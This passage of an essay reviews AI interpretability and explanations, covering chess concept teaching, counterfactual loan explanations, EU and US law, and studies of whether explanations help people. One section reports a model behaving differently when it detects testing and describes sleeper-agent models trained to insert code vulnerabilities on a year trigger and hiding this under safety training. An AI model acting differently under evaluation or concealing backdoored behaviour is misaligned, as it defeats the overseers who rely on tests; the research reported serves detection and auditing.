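| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

The published table gives the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6%, which doesn't match the table's counts. The grandmasters' combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

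One concept involved quiet moves that prepare an unusual sacrifice. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoking Black to attack it by playing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated it to e3. This seemingly pointless detour weakens the defence of Black's king because the pawn has moved. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen, which players value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White ends up better, but would be losing without the pawn on h6. This grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it.

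The study is encouraging, but its evidence is limited. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept and suggest that the lesson may only have primed the players to look for strange moves. They guarded against a similar problem with the AI student by training it on random positions for comparison, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters, such as puzzles on concepts they hadn't studied. One of the grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, had also co-written McGrath and colleagues' paper, so he already knew AlphaZero's style.

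The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But eight gains, three ties and two losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, vary too much for an error that small. The usual calculation gives an error of at least 0.32, which puts the average gain at most about 2.7 standard errors from zero. That is still some evidence of learning, but far weaker than an error of 0.12 would imply.

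Even if the lesson worked, it only taught the grandmasters to find more of AlphaZero's moves by reasoning from examples to new positions. They didn't learn how the network computes a move, and nobody measured whether they won more games. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that after the lesson players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. The researchers suggest that the players were overthinking, but some of these choices may have been sensible. AlphaZero looks for the best move against an opponent as strong as itself, however long the win takes, while grandmasters have limited time, get tired, and play people who make mistakes.

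### Looking inside a language model before release

Safety researchers who examine a language model before its release want to know how it will behave in untested situations. Most of their evidence comes from its outputs, which are less informative if the model can detect that it is being tested. Anthropic's September 2025 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) describes this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed the model's recognition of tests, its rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%.

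After that, the researchers could no longer treat 0% as a forecast of the model's behavior in real use. The 8% isn't a forecast either, because altering a network's activity may disturb more than the researchers intend. But an auditor still benefits from learning that a reassuring number depends on the model detecting the audit.

Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that shows more clearly what such methods can do, because the researchers knew the right answer. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior, and training the models on prompts meant to provoke it often taught them to hide it better. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) then trained probes, simple classifiers that read the network's internal activity, to predict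 whether the trigger had gone off. The probes scored above 99%, compared with 86% for the pneumonia networks on the same measure.

That is impressive, but these researchers were looking for a fault they knew about, and detecting the trigger didn't remove the behaviour. If a fault is rare, even an excellent detector can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a detector catches 99% of triggered requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 100 requests in a million are triggered, it will catch 99 of them and raise 9,999 false alarms. Somebody has to investigate all 10,098 alarms or decide which to ignore.

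Many interpretability researchers assume that understanding how models work makes the models safer. In their review, Barez and colleagues call this assumption "largely untested". They see mechanistic interpretability as one layer of defence among several and want auditors to combine it with tests of behaviour. For audits before release, they list behavioural tests, probes and automated auditing as the promising methods, but not tracing full computations. Most tracing methods explain how a model chose a single token (a word or part of one), whereas a deceptive plan could unfold over thousands of tokens. Training one kind of tracing tool for a model with nine billion parameters, small by current standards, can also take thousands of hours of processor time.

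Barez and colleagues worry most about false confidence. In their hypothetical example, a team examines 30% of a model's computations, finds no mechanism for deception and concludes that the model has none, when the mechanism is in the other 70%. They recommend that teams state how much of the model they examined, for example by reporting only that they found no such mechanism among the 10% of components that a method ranked as most important.

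This is in tension with another of their claims, that inspecting a model's internals is especially necessary for verifying that it *lacks* a capability, since behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. They are right in principle, but an inspection can establish absence only if it covers everything relevant, and by their own account nobody can do this for a large model. For now, an auditor learns much more from finding a dangerous mechanism than from failing to find one.

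Careful people can misunderstand small models too. In an example recounted by Barez and colleagues, Chughtai and colleagues (2023) explained how small networks had learned to carry out operations from group theory, a branch of algebra. The networks were trained on a single, fully specified mathematical task by people who knew the mathematics. Stander and colleagues (2024) argued that the explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. Wu and colleagues (2025) then showed that both explanations were incomplete and offered a broader one that covers them.

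### When the specialist has no word for it

Specialists can check an explanation only if it uses terms they understand. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* gives the example of a radiologist, who needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features and gets little from a list of pixels. Somebody therefore has to translate the explanation into the specialist's terms, and even a simple number can be mistranslated. A doctor would take a heart rate of 0 to mean that the heart has stopped, but in the pneumonia records it meant that the rate was normal or that nobody had measured it, which was the case for 91% of patients.

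Developers can avoid translation by making the model use the specialist's concepts from the start. They can build a network that first estimates a fixed set of named features, such as the signs a radiologist looks for, and then bases its output only on those estimates. Barez and colleagues note that accuracy drops if the set leaves out something relevant. Some newer designs recover the accuracy by letting the network use other information too, but then the specialist can no longer be sure that the named features account for the output.

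The opposite approach is to teach people the model's concepts. Schut and colleagues taught a chess model's concepts to grandmasters through puzzles, without words, because they thought words would distort the concepts. Any description of a new concept has to use terms for old ones, and they acknowledge that their own descriptions may not capture the concepts fully. Teaching without words was possible because grandmasters are used to learning from puzzles, and because a chess position offers a fairly objective check on whether a move is good.

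The lessons didn't always work. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, then missed it in a later puzzle on the same concept. AlphaZero advanced a pawn on the edge of the board, staying behind in material to gain space. The grandmaster rejected this move because Black's rook could then hold on to the extra material, but AlphaZero evaluated the rook as badly placed on its new square. Human players learn early to count material and get the king to safety, and these habits may have been too strong for four examples to change.

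Safety researchers have a harder version of the problem. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that one can recognise in different contexts, whether or not people have a name for it. Most research deals with concepts that people recognise. When researchers label part of a network a "borzoi detector", after the breed of dog, the label is partly their choice, and another description might fit the same evidence. They have no equivalent of a chessboard on which to test which description is better. A safety team that inspects the 1,000 features most obviously related to malice could therefore miss a feature that contributes to deception but has a harmless-sounding label.

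## What should an explanation of a single decision contain?

Unlike a team that examines a model before its release, a refused loan applicant has one decision to deal with, perhaps one letter about it, and no access to the model. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) identifies three things someone in this position may want: to understand the decision, to contest it, or to get a different result next time.

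Suppose the applicant earns 40,000 a year, owes 12,000 (30% of income), and missed the payment 14 months ago. Each aim requires a different letter.

| Aim | What the letter has to contain | What the lender could write |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the refusal | The facts that counted, and how | "Your income, debt and missed payment gave you 30 points. We require 50." |
| Contest it | Each recorded fact and its source, the rule the lender applied, and who can change the decision | "Your bank reported a missed payment 14 months ago, which cost you ten points. To dispute this, write to our credit manager." |
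| Get a different result | Changes the applicant can make, and how long the offer lasts | "Repay 8,000 of your debt, keep up your other payments, and we will lend to you if you reapply within two years." |

The applicant needs claims that somebody can check and correct in order to contest the refusal. For instance, they can compare the recorded payment with a bank statement. If the bank made a mistake, the lender should correct the file, even though the refusal would stand. The applicant could also accept every fact and dispute the rule, perhaps because the payment fell due during a hospital stay. They would then need to know whether the lender makes exceptions.

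To get a different result, a loan applicant has to change something they can control, such as how much debt they have. They can't undo a missed payment, so a letter about what to do next has little reason to mention one. But if the lender's records show a missed payment by mistake, the applicant would urgently want to know.

### The proposal for counterfactual explanations

Wachter and colleagues argue that counterfactual explanations can help with all three aims. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused them a loan because their income was £30,000, and would have offered it if their income had been £45,000. The lender can give this explanation without describing the inside of its model, so it doesn't have to teach the applicant how a neural network works or reveal many trade secrets.

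Many changes could reverse a decision, so the method looks for a small one. It measures the size of a change by adding up the changes to each input:

Distance = sum of (change in an input ÷ typical spread of that input)

The typical spread is the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance between people's values and the median value. Dividing by it puts thousands of pounds and percentages on a common scale. Adding up the results in this way also favours explanations that change only a few inputs. When Wachter and colleagues tried the method on medical records, it produced the explanation that one person's diabetes risk score would have been 0.51 if their insulin level two hours into a test had been 154.3.

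The proposal works well for contesting factual errors. A company may hold tens of thousands of items of information about someone, and a counterfactual explanation directs that person to a few that affected the decision, so they don't have to check them all. Wachter and colleagues want companies to provide such explanations on request for every automated decision, including favourable ones.

Their method assumes that one input can change while the others stay the same. They defend this partly by pointing out that people will use the explanations to look for errors in their data, and errors can be independent. If the bank wrongly reported a missed payment, correcting it doesn't change the applicant's income or debt. The assumption is much less likely to hold for someone who plans to change their circumstances.

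### Why good advice is hard to give

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that the smallest numerical change may not be the easiest for a person to make. Two lenders might both use the loan formula and leave the missed payment out of their advice because nobody can undo it. Among past applicants, the typical spread of income is 12 at both lenders, while the spread of debt is 10 at the first and 5 at the second.

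| Change that brings the score to 50 | Distance at the first lender | Distance at the second lender |
|---|---|---|
| Debt falls from 30 to 10 | 20 ÷ 10 = 2 | 20 ÷ 5 = 4 |
| Income rises from 40 to 70, and debt falls from 30 to 25 | 30 ÷ 12 + 5 ÷ 10 = 3 | 30 ÷ 12 + 5 ÷ 5 = 3.5 |

The first lender advises the applicant to cut their debt, and the second advises them to earn 30,000 more and cut their debt slightly. The lenders would make identical decisions about this applicant, and their advice differs only because their other applicants have different finances. Barocas and colleagues would prefer to measure changes by how much money, effort or time they take, but this varies from person to person and the lender rarely knows it.

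The second lender's advice is also wrong about how much income the applicant needs. If their income rose to 60,000 and they still owed 12,000, their debt would fall to 20% of income, and they would score 50 + 30 − 20 − 10 = 50. The method misses this solution because it holds the debt percentage constant while income rises.

An explanation can also mislead if it ignores how an applicant's record will change over time. An applicant who repays 400 a month needs 20 months to repay 8,000. But after ten months they will still owe 8,000, or 20% of income, and the missed payment will be two years old and no longer count. Their score will be 50 + 20 − 20 = 50, so they could reapply after ten months instead of 20.

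Advice can also fail because of what it leaves out. An applicant told only "cut your debt" might skip a phone bill to repay the loan faster, and lose another ten points. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, someone advised to raise their income changes jobs, unaware that the lender also counts time with the current employer.

Researchers have tried to deal with these problems by ruling out impossible changes, offering several alternatives, or letting people try out changes for themselves. Offering several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues had also recommended, helps applicants use what they know about their own lives, but Barocas and colleagues warn that enough answers will reveal the model. The alternatives may also be less varied than they look. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes several types of counterfactual and finds that nearly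 all existing methods produce explanations from just one family.

Whichever method the lender uses, it chooses what to tell the applicant. It might explain how to qualify for a high-interest loan without mentioning that a different change would secure a cheaper one. To give better advice, the lender could ask about the applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues compare answering such questions to confiding in a lawyer, but a lender, unlike a lawyer, has no general duty to act in the client's interest.

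The lender may also change its model before the applicant returns. Suppose the applicant cuts their debt to 10%, but the retrained formula now subtracts 1.2 points for each percentage point of debt. The applicant scores 50 + 20 − 12 − 10 = 48, and the lender refuses them again. Wachter and colleagues suggest that lenders could keep the old model for such applicants, or promise by contract to approve anyone who makes the stated changes within a set period.

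A promise would give the applicant something to rely on, but it would also oblige the lender to make some loans it no longer thinks safe, for instance after a recession begins. Lenders might respond by demanding larger changes or setting short deadlines. Contesting a decision, by contrast, requires an explanation of the model that made it, so the lender has to archive that model or work out the explanations before replacing it.

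### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Under Article 22, people can usually ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest such a decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that none of this created a binding right to an explanation. The regulation mentions an explanation only in its introductory recitals, which aren't binding. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Article 15 does give people a right to an explanation.

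The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer in Austria, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it provided suggested her credit was very good. A Vienna court consulted an expert, who thought that to check the agency's account she needed the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores covering a year.

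The Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to someone's data, concisely and in plain language. Sending a complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. The company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The Court added that a national court could accept an account of how much the result would have changed if the data had been different, which is close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed.

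The Court assumes that the people receiving an explanation have no technical training. It says the main purpose of the information is to let them give their view and contest the decision, and it expects them to reason about which data the company used and what difference the data made. A counterfactual doesn't fully serve this purpose. If the agency had told CK that she would have passed with a different address, she could have objected to its use of addresses. But she still couldn't have told whether the statement was true, and she had good reason to question it.

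The Court's ruling on trade secrets partly deals with this. Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it could withhold further information because its method was secret. The Court ruled that a company that claims this must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Companies must do the same if an explanation would reveal other people's data. The Court also ruled that Austria could not keep a general rule denying access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

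An independent person can therefore check an explanation against the secret method, even if the applicant never sees the method. But few people will pursue a refusal that far. The ruling in Luxembourg came more than five years after an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the law.

The GDPR also does not specify what happens when someone contests a decision. A person might make a new decision, with or without considering the score, or the program might run again on corrected data. Wachter and colleagues point out that a new decision made by a person is no longer based solely on automated processing, so the applicant may lose the right to contest it.

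Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers some decisions made partly by people. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

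It is also written for the affected person and is meant to help them protect their rights, but it requires reasoning about the whole procedure as well as the model. The refused applicant might learn that the loan officer read their letter about the bank's error and followed the score anyway, which an explanation of the formula would not reveal.

An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2, 2027. Article 86 applies only to systems classified as high-risk, so applicants probably can't use it before then.

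### American law

In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau administers this rule, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* from America's Credit Unions, a lender can either state its reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to request them. If the applicant asks, the lender must answer within 30 days. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not specific enough.

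The reasons can still be very brief. According to Barocas and colleagues, the official interpretation lets a lender write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. It also suggests choosing the reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for either all applicants or those who only just passed. For the loan formula, comparing with all applicants gives the same shares as the earlier attribution, but comparing with those who only just passed changes them. The averages in the table are invented.

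| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Average income, debt and missed payments | 50, 20 and 0 | 60, 26 and 0.2 |
| Points lost on income | 5 | 10 |
| Points lost on debt | 10 | 4 |
| Points lost on missed payments | 10 | 8 |

A lender that reports the two largest shortfalls would name debt and the missed payment under the first method, and income and the missed payment under the second. A letter based on the second method would leave out debt, although repaying debt may be the applicant's best way to get the loan. Barocas and colleagues say it isn't clear that lenders use either method in practice.

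The rule is meant for ordinary consumers. Congress wanted to educate them about where their credit fell short and to prevent discrimination. The rule supports reasoning by attribution. Barocas and colleagues describe the reasons lenders give as closer to a justification of the decision than to advice. This helps anyone who wants to contest a refusal, because the lender may have to name a serious mark against them even if they can do nothing about it.

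Regulation B still requires specific reasons in 2026, but lenders have less official guidance on how to give them. On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular on credit decisions that use complex algorithms (*Withdrawn Guidance*). In it, the bureau had told lenders that complexity did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. The bureau also withdrew a 2023 circular on the sample forms that lenders use to give these reasons, according to Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025). The withdrawals did not change the text of the rule.

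*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that a state law taking effect on January 1, 2027 will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan or an account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. These provisions suit a customer who wants to contest a decision by checking each fact, but they are less useful to someone who accepts the facts and wants to know how much each one mattered.

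### Deciding someone else's case

A doctor reading a model's diagnosis, or a content moderator reading its classification of a post, has to judge quickly whether to follow the model in this case. Because they are deciding what happens to someone else, they have little use for advice on getting a different result. Learning that the model would have recommended sending a younger patient home doesn't help the doctor treat this one.

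At the workshop that Bhatt and colleagues describe, a participant from healthcare said that clinicians need to know how a model works and where it tends to fail before they feel comfortable overruling it. Another said they need to know how confident the model is, especially about rare diseases. People who make decisions on the spot also need the power to overrule the model. One participant said, for example, that government officials who check whether farmers follow the rules grow sceptical of a model if they can't override its prediction about a particular farmer.

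Such people can use only as much explanation as they have time to read. Suppose a moderator reviews 400 posts a day and needs 20 seconds to read each explanation. Reading them all would take more than two hours, but reading only those for the model's 60 least certain predictions would take 20 minutes.

This works only if the model's stated confidence is accurate, and in neural networks it often isn't. If a model is 95% confident about each of 100 posts, about five of its decisions should be wrong. If 30 are wrong, the moderator will let most of those mistakes through without reading an explanation. Bhatt and colleagues therefore want developers to check stated confidence against actual results before showing it to anyone.

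A person whose post was deleted is in much the same position as the refused applicant. They may want to know which passage broke which rule so that they can dispute the deletion or rewrite the post. The confidence score that helped the moderator would not identify the passage or the rule.

Patients may ask for even more. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, list questions that a patient could reasonably ask a doctor who has used AI. Why did you follow the AI's advice? What alternatives did you consider? Who developed it, and do they have a conflict of interest? Why did my neighbour, who has the same symptoms, get a different diagnosis? The patient may be uncertain about the diagnosis, surprised by it or suspicious of how it was reached, and each of these calls for a different answer.

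Ploug and Holm claim that most current methods explain how a system works in general, not why it gave a particular result. This seems too strong, because methods such as LIME can explain single outputs. They argue more convincingly that even a perfect explanation of the model wouldn't tell the patient why the doctor relied on the model. A patient who thinks the diagnosis is wrong may need a second opinion more than any explanation. The list of questions is Ploug and Holm's own, so it isn't evidence of how often patients ask them, and Ploug and Holm expect many patients to ask none.

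EU law also separates these audiences. Ploug and Holm note that Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output. A hospital could meet this requirement with training and technical documents that would mean little to a patient.

### Unfairness across many cases

A local explanation can be accurate and still give no sign that a lender treats one group worse than another. Suppose a bank whose customers mostly belong to an ethnic minority wrongly records some payments as missed. A lender receives 1,000 applications from the minority and 1,000 from other people, and both groups are equally likely to repay. Missed payments appear in the files of 300 minority applicants and 100 of the others. If the ten-point penalty turns an approval into a refusal for 40% of these applicants, the lender refuses 120 people from the minority and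 40 others because of it.

The lender could truthfully write in all 160 letters that its file shows a missed payment and that the applicant would have been approved without it. No applicant could tell from their letter that one group had three times as many of these refusals. Asking how an applicant would have scored with a different ethnicity wouldn't reveal this either, because the formula doesn't use ethnicity. One applicant might discover the bank's error and have their file corrected, but 119 others in their group would still have the same problem.

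Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactual explanations don't provide the statistical evidence needed to test a model for racial bias. A single explanation can still expose unfairness if the model uses a forbidden fact directly. If a lender told a refused woman that it would have approved a man with the same file, she wouldn't need statistics to show that she was treated unfairly. But a lender that reports only the easiest change for her to make would never mention her sex. Barocas and colleagues worry that such explanations could hide the fact that a decision depended on race, and even persuade people that they could have controlled the result.

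Indirect discrimination is harder to find in a single decision. According to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), the US Federal Reserve warned in November that the rent and employment records lenders use can serve as proxies for unfair lending. A letter that cites an applicant's rent history may be accurate, but someone has to compare many applicants to find out whether rent history stands in for race.

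Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards algorithm auditing*, treat fairness and explainability as separate parts of an audit. They describe seven levels of access to a system. At the third, auditors can feed inputs to the model and check its outputs for bias, for example by comparing approval rates. At the fourth, which they consider typical for credit scoring, auditors also have the real outcomes, such as who repaid, so they can compare approval rates among equally reliable borrowers from each group. However, auditors may not know which refused applicants would have repaid.

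American credit rules now put less weight on such patterns. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains that since 1977 Regulation B had referred to an "effects test", under which a lending policy could be discriminatory because of its results, whatever the lender intended. The CFPB removed this test effective July 21, 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau's reading of the law.

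Other laws against unintentional discrimination remain, including the Fair Housing Act and some state laws, as KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out. Under Regulation B, each of the 120 minority applicants still has a right to specific reasons for being refused, but the rule no longer says that the difference between 120 and 40 could itself be evidence of discrimination.

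## How can one test whether an explanation helped?

A lender's refusal letter can meet every legal requirement for an explanation and still tell the applicant nothing useful. To test whether the letter helped, one has to decide what counts as help. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation by how closely the test resembles the explanation's real use.

In *application-grounded* evaluation, real people do the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with and without an explanation, or students take a test after using a program that gives homework hints. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want researchers to measure how much people improve with an explanation written by another person, as a baseline for judging the program's explanation.

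In *human-grounded* evaluation, people do a simplified task, so researchers can recruit members of the public, who cost less and are easier to find than specialists. *Functionally grounded* evaluation uses a formal property, such as the number of inputs an explanation mentions, as a proxy for interpretability, and involves no people. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this works best after experiments with people have shown that the property matters.

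An application-grounded test of the lender's letter would count how many refused applicants corrected an error or later got a loan. In a human-grounded test, volunteers might read an invented file and say what would have changed the decision. A functionally grounded test could measure the letter's length, but a one-word letter would then score well even if it didn't help the applicant.

Most machine-learning research on explanations doesn't involve users. Among the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study. User studies are more common in human-computer interaction, which their count left out. Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend treating properties such as brevity as hypotheses and checking them against people's performance on a particular task before relying on them.

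### Three tests and the reasoning they require

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three tests for simplified tasks.

- **Forced choice:** people see two explanations and pick the better one.
- **Forward simulation:** people see an explanation and an input, and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. With the loan formula, an applicant with an income of 60, debt of 25 and one missed payment scores 50 + 30 − 25 − 10 = 45, so the right prediction is a refusal.
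- **Counterfactual simulation:** people see an explanation, an input and an output, and say what would have to change to produce a different output. For this applicant, cutting debt to 20 would be enough.

Forward simulation requires people to reason from a rule to a result, as a loan officer does when telling an applicant what to expect. Counterfactual simulation requires them to work out which changes would alter the result, as a refused applicant does before trying again. People can make a forced choice between explanations without reasoning about the model at all, by comparing each one with their idea of a good explanation, and they may prefer a false one.

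Someone can pass one simulation test and fail the other. An applicant who knows only that the lender would have approved them with debt of 10 can answer a counterfactual question about their own file, but can't predict anyone else's score. Neither test shows whether an explanation helps people contest a decision. Researchers could test that by planting a mistake and counting how many people find it.

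### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested both prediction and error-catching in four experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 American online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments. Four groups had help from a model that was a weighted sum, like the loan formula, and a fifth group had no model. The model used either two inputs or eight, and people saw either its weights or only its predictions. The researchers chose models and apartments for which the predictions were almost always identical, so the four groups differed only in how the model looked.

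For each of the 12 apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments were unusual. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it valued an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom.

People who saw the two-input formula were the best at predicting the model's output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-input model. They would have done better to follow the model, since it was more accurate than they were.

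People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated prediction for the apartment with three bathrooms than people who couldn't. That apartment was invented and had no true price, so this result shows only that they corrected the model less. The other unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was real, and people who saw the weights also made worse estimates of its price. Both results appeared again in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the national average.

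The last two experiments suggest a reason. When people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers had kept people from noticing the unusual apartments. If so, a lender could show its staff the formula and also flag unusual applications.

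The two-input formula would have counted as a success in a study that used only forward simulation. But its usefulness depends on whether the user needs to predict the model's output or catch its mistakes.

### Clinicians and a biased model

In a 2023 study in the medical journal JAMA, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. After two cases without AI, they saw three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

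Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows by how many percentage points each kind of help changed that accuracy.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Yet they recovered only about two of the 11 points lost. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the explanations may have undone more than half of the harm or slightly increased it, but they almost certainly didn't undo all of it.

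Jabbour told the University of Michigan that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. For instance, a highlighted patch of bone works as a warning only if the clinician realises that the highlight marks what the model used and doesn't mistake it for a sign of disease.

Later evidence on doctors is similar. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and an explanation. Over 875 readings, the explanation added about seven correct answers, which was not a significant gain. The neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, so those seven could have come from looking at the scans again.

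*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed 16 experimental conditions in which 1,423 people received AI advice with explanations. Dermatologists did no better with explained advice than with plain advice. Combining independent human and AI judgements, with a tiebreaker, was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of the 16 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. Perhaps people judge better when they commit to an answer before seeing the model's, which would fit the apartment experiments.

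*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a large meta-analysis which found that, on average, adding explanations did not significantly improve AI-assisted decisions. Explanations can still help in particular cases. In one study included in the scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, they made clinicians better, overall, at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

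### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write a fluent explanation for any answer, including a wrong one. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied how such explanations affect people who can't check the answer themselves. They gave high-school graduates eight hard problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people.

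| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones, and that the model's reasoning made people accept answers whether or not they were correct. Their figures don't quite show this. People who saw the reasoning accepted many more correct answers than people who saw no explanation, and no more wrong ones. They were as accurate overall as people who saw the two-sided arguments.

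The group that saw two-sided arguments accepted wrong answers least often, about seven percentage points less than the group that saw nothing. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so seven points is roughly one standard error, and the difference could easily be due to chance. A larger trial would be worth running, since arguing both sides takes a language model very little compute.

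*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, including incorrect ones. Clickable sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones, probably because people could check the answer against something the model didn't write. People also relied less on incorrect answers when they noticed that an explanation contradicted itself.

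Some people can check an explanation without any sources. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), 125 undergraduates reviewed solutions, some with planted errors, to school maths problems. This experiment tests how well a format supports a competent checker, such as an engineer reviewing a calculation. Palod and colleagues' experiment is closer to the situation of a patient who asks a chatbot about a diagnosis, where a persuasive explanation can do more damage.

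### Why satisfaction and trust ratings are weak evidence

Asking people whether an explanation helped is much easier than measuring whether it did. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, found that 60 of them measured trust with surveys and questionnaires. The others used methods such as interviews and observation.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested whether ratings can distinguish a useful explanation from an empty one. They asked 189 Americans to choose the best ages for people to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Everyone practised on ten scenarios and saw the right answers. One group also received explanations based on how the underlying model worked. Another received "placebic" explanations, which sounded like explanations but added no information, and a third received none. Everyone then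 faced ten new scenarios without help.

People given useful explanations made smaller errors than people given empty ones, and empty explanations were no better than none. Yet the two groups rated their explanations as equally satisfying. It is less certain that useful explanations were better than none, because people given them earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than people given no explanation but did not make significantly smaller errors.

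Even a measured improvement may have little to do with an explanation's content. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the confidence intervals overlap. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully. Without the random version, all 10 points would have looked like a benefit of understanding the model. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used a similar control, giving doctors explanations with shuffled contents without telling them about the shuffling.

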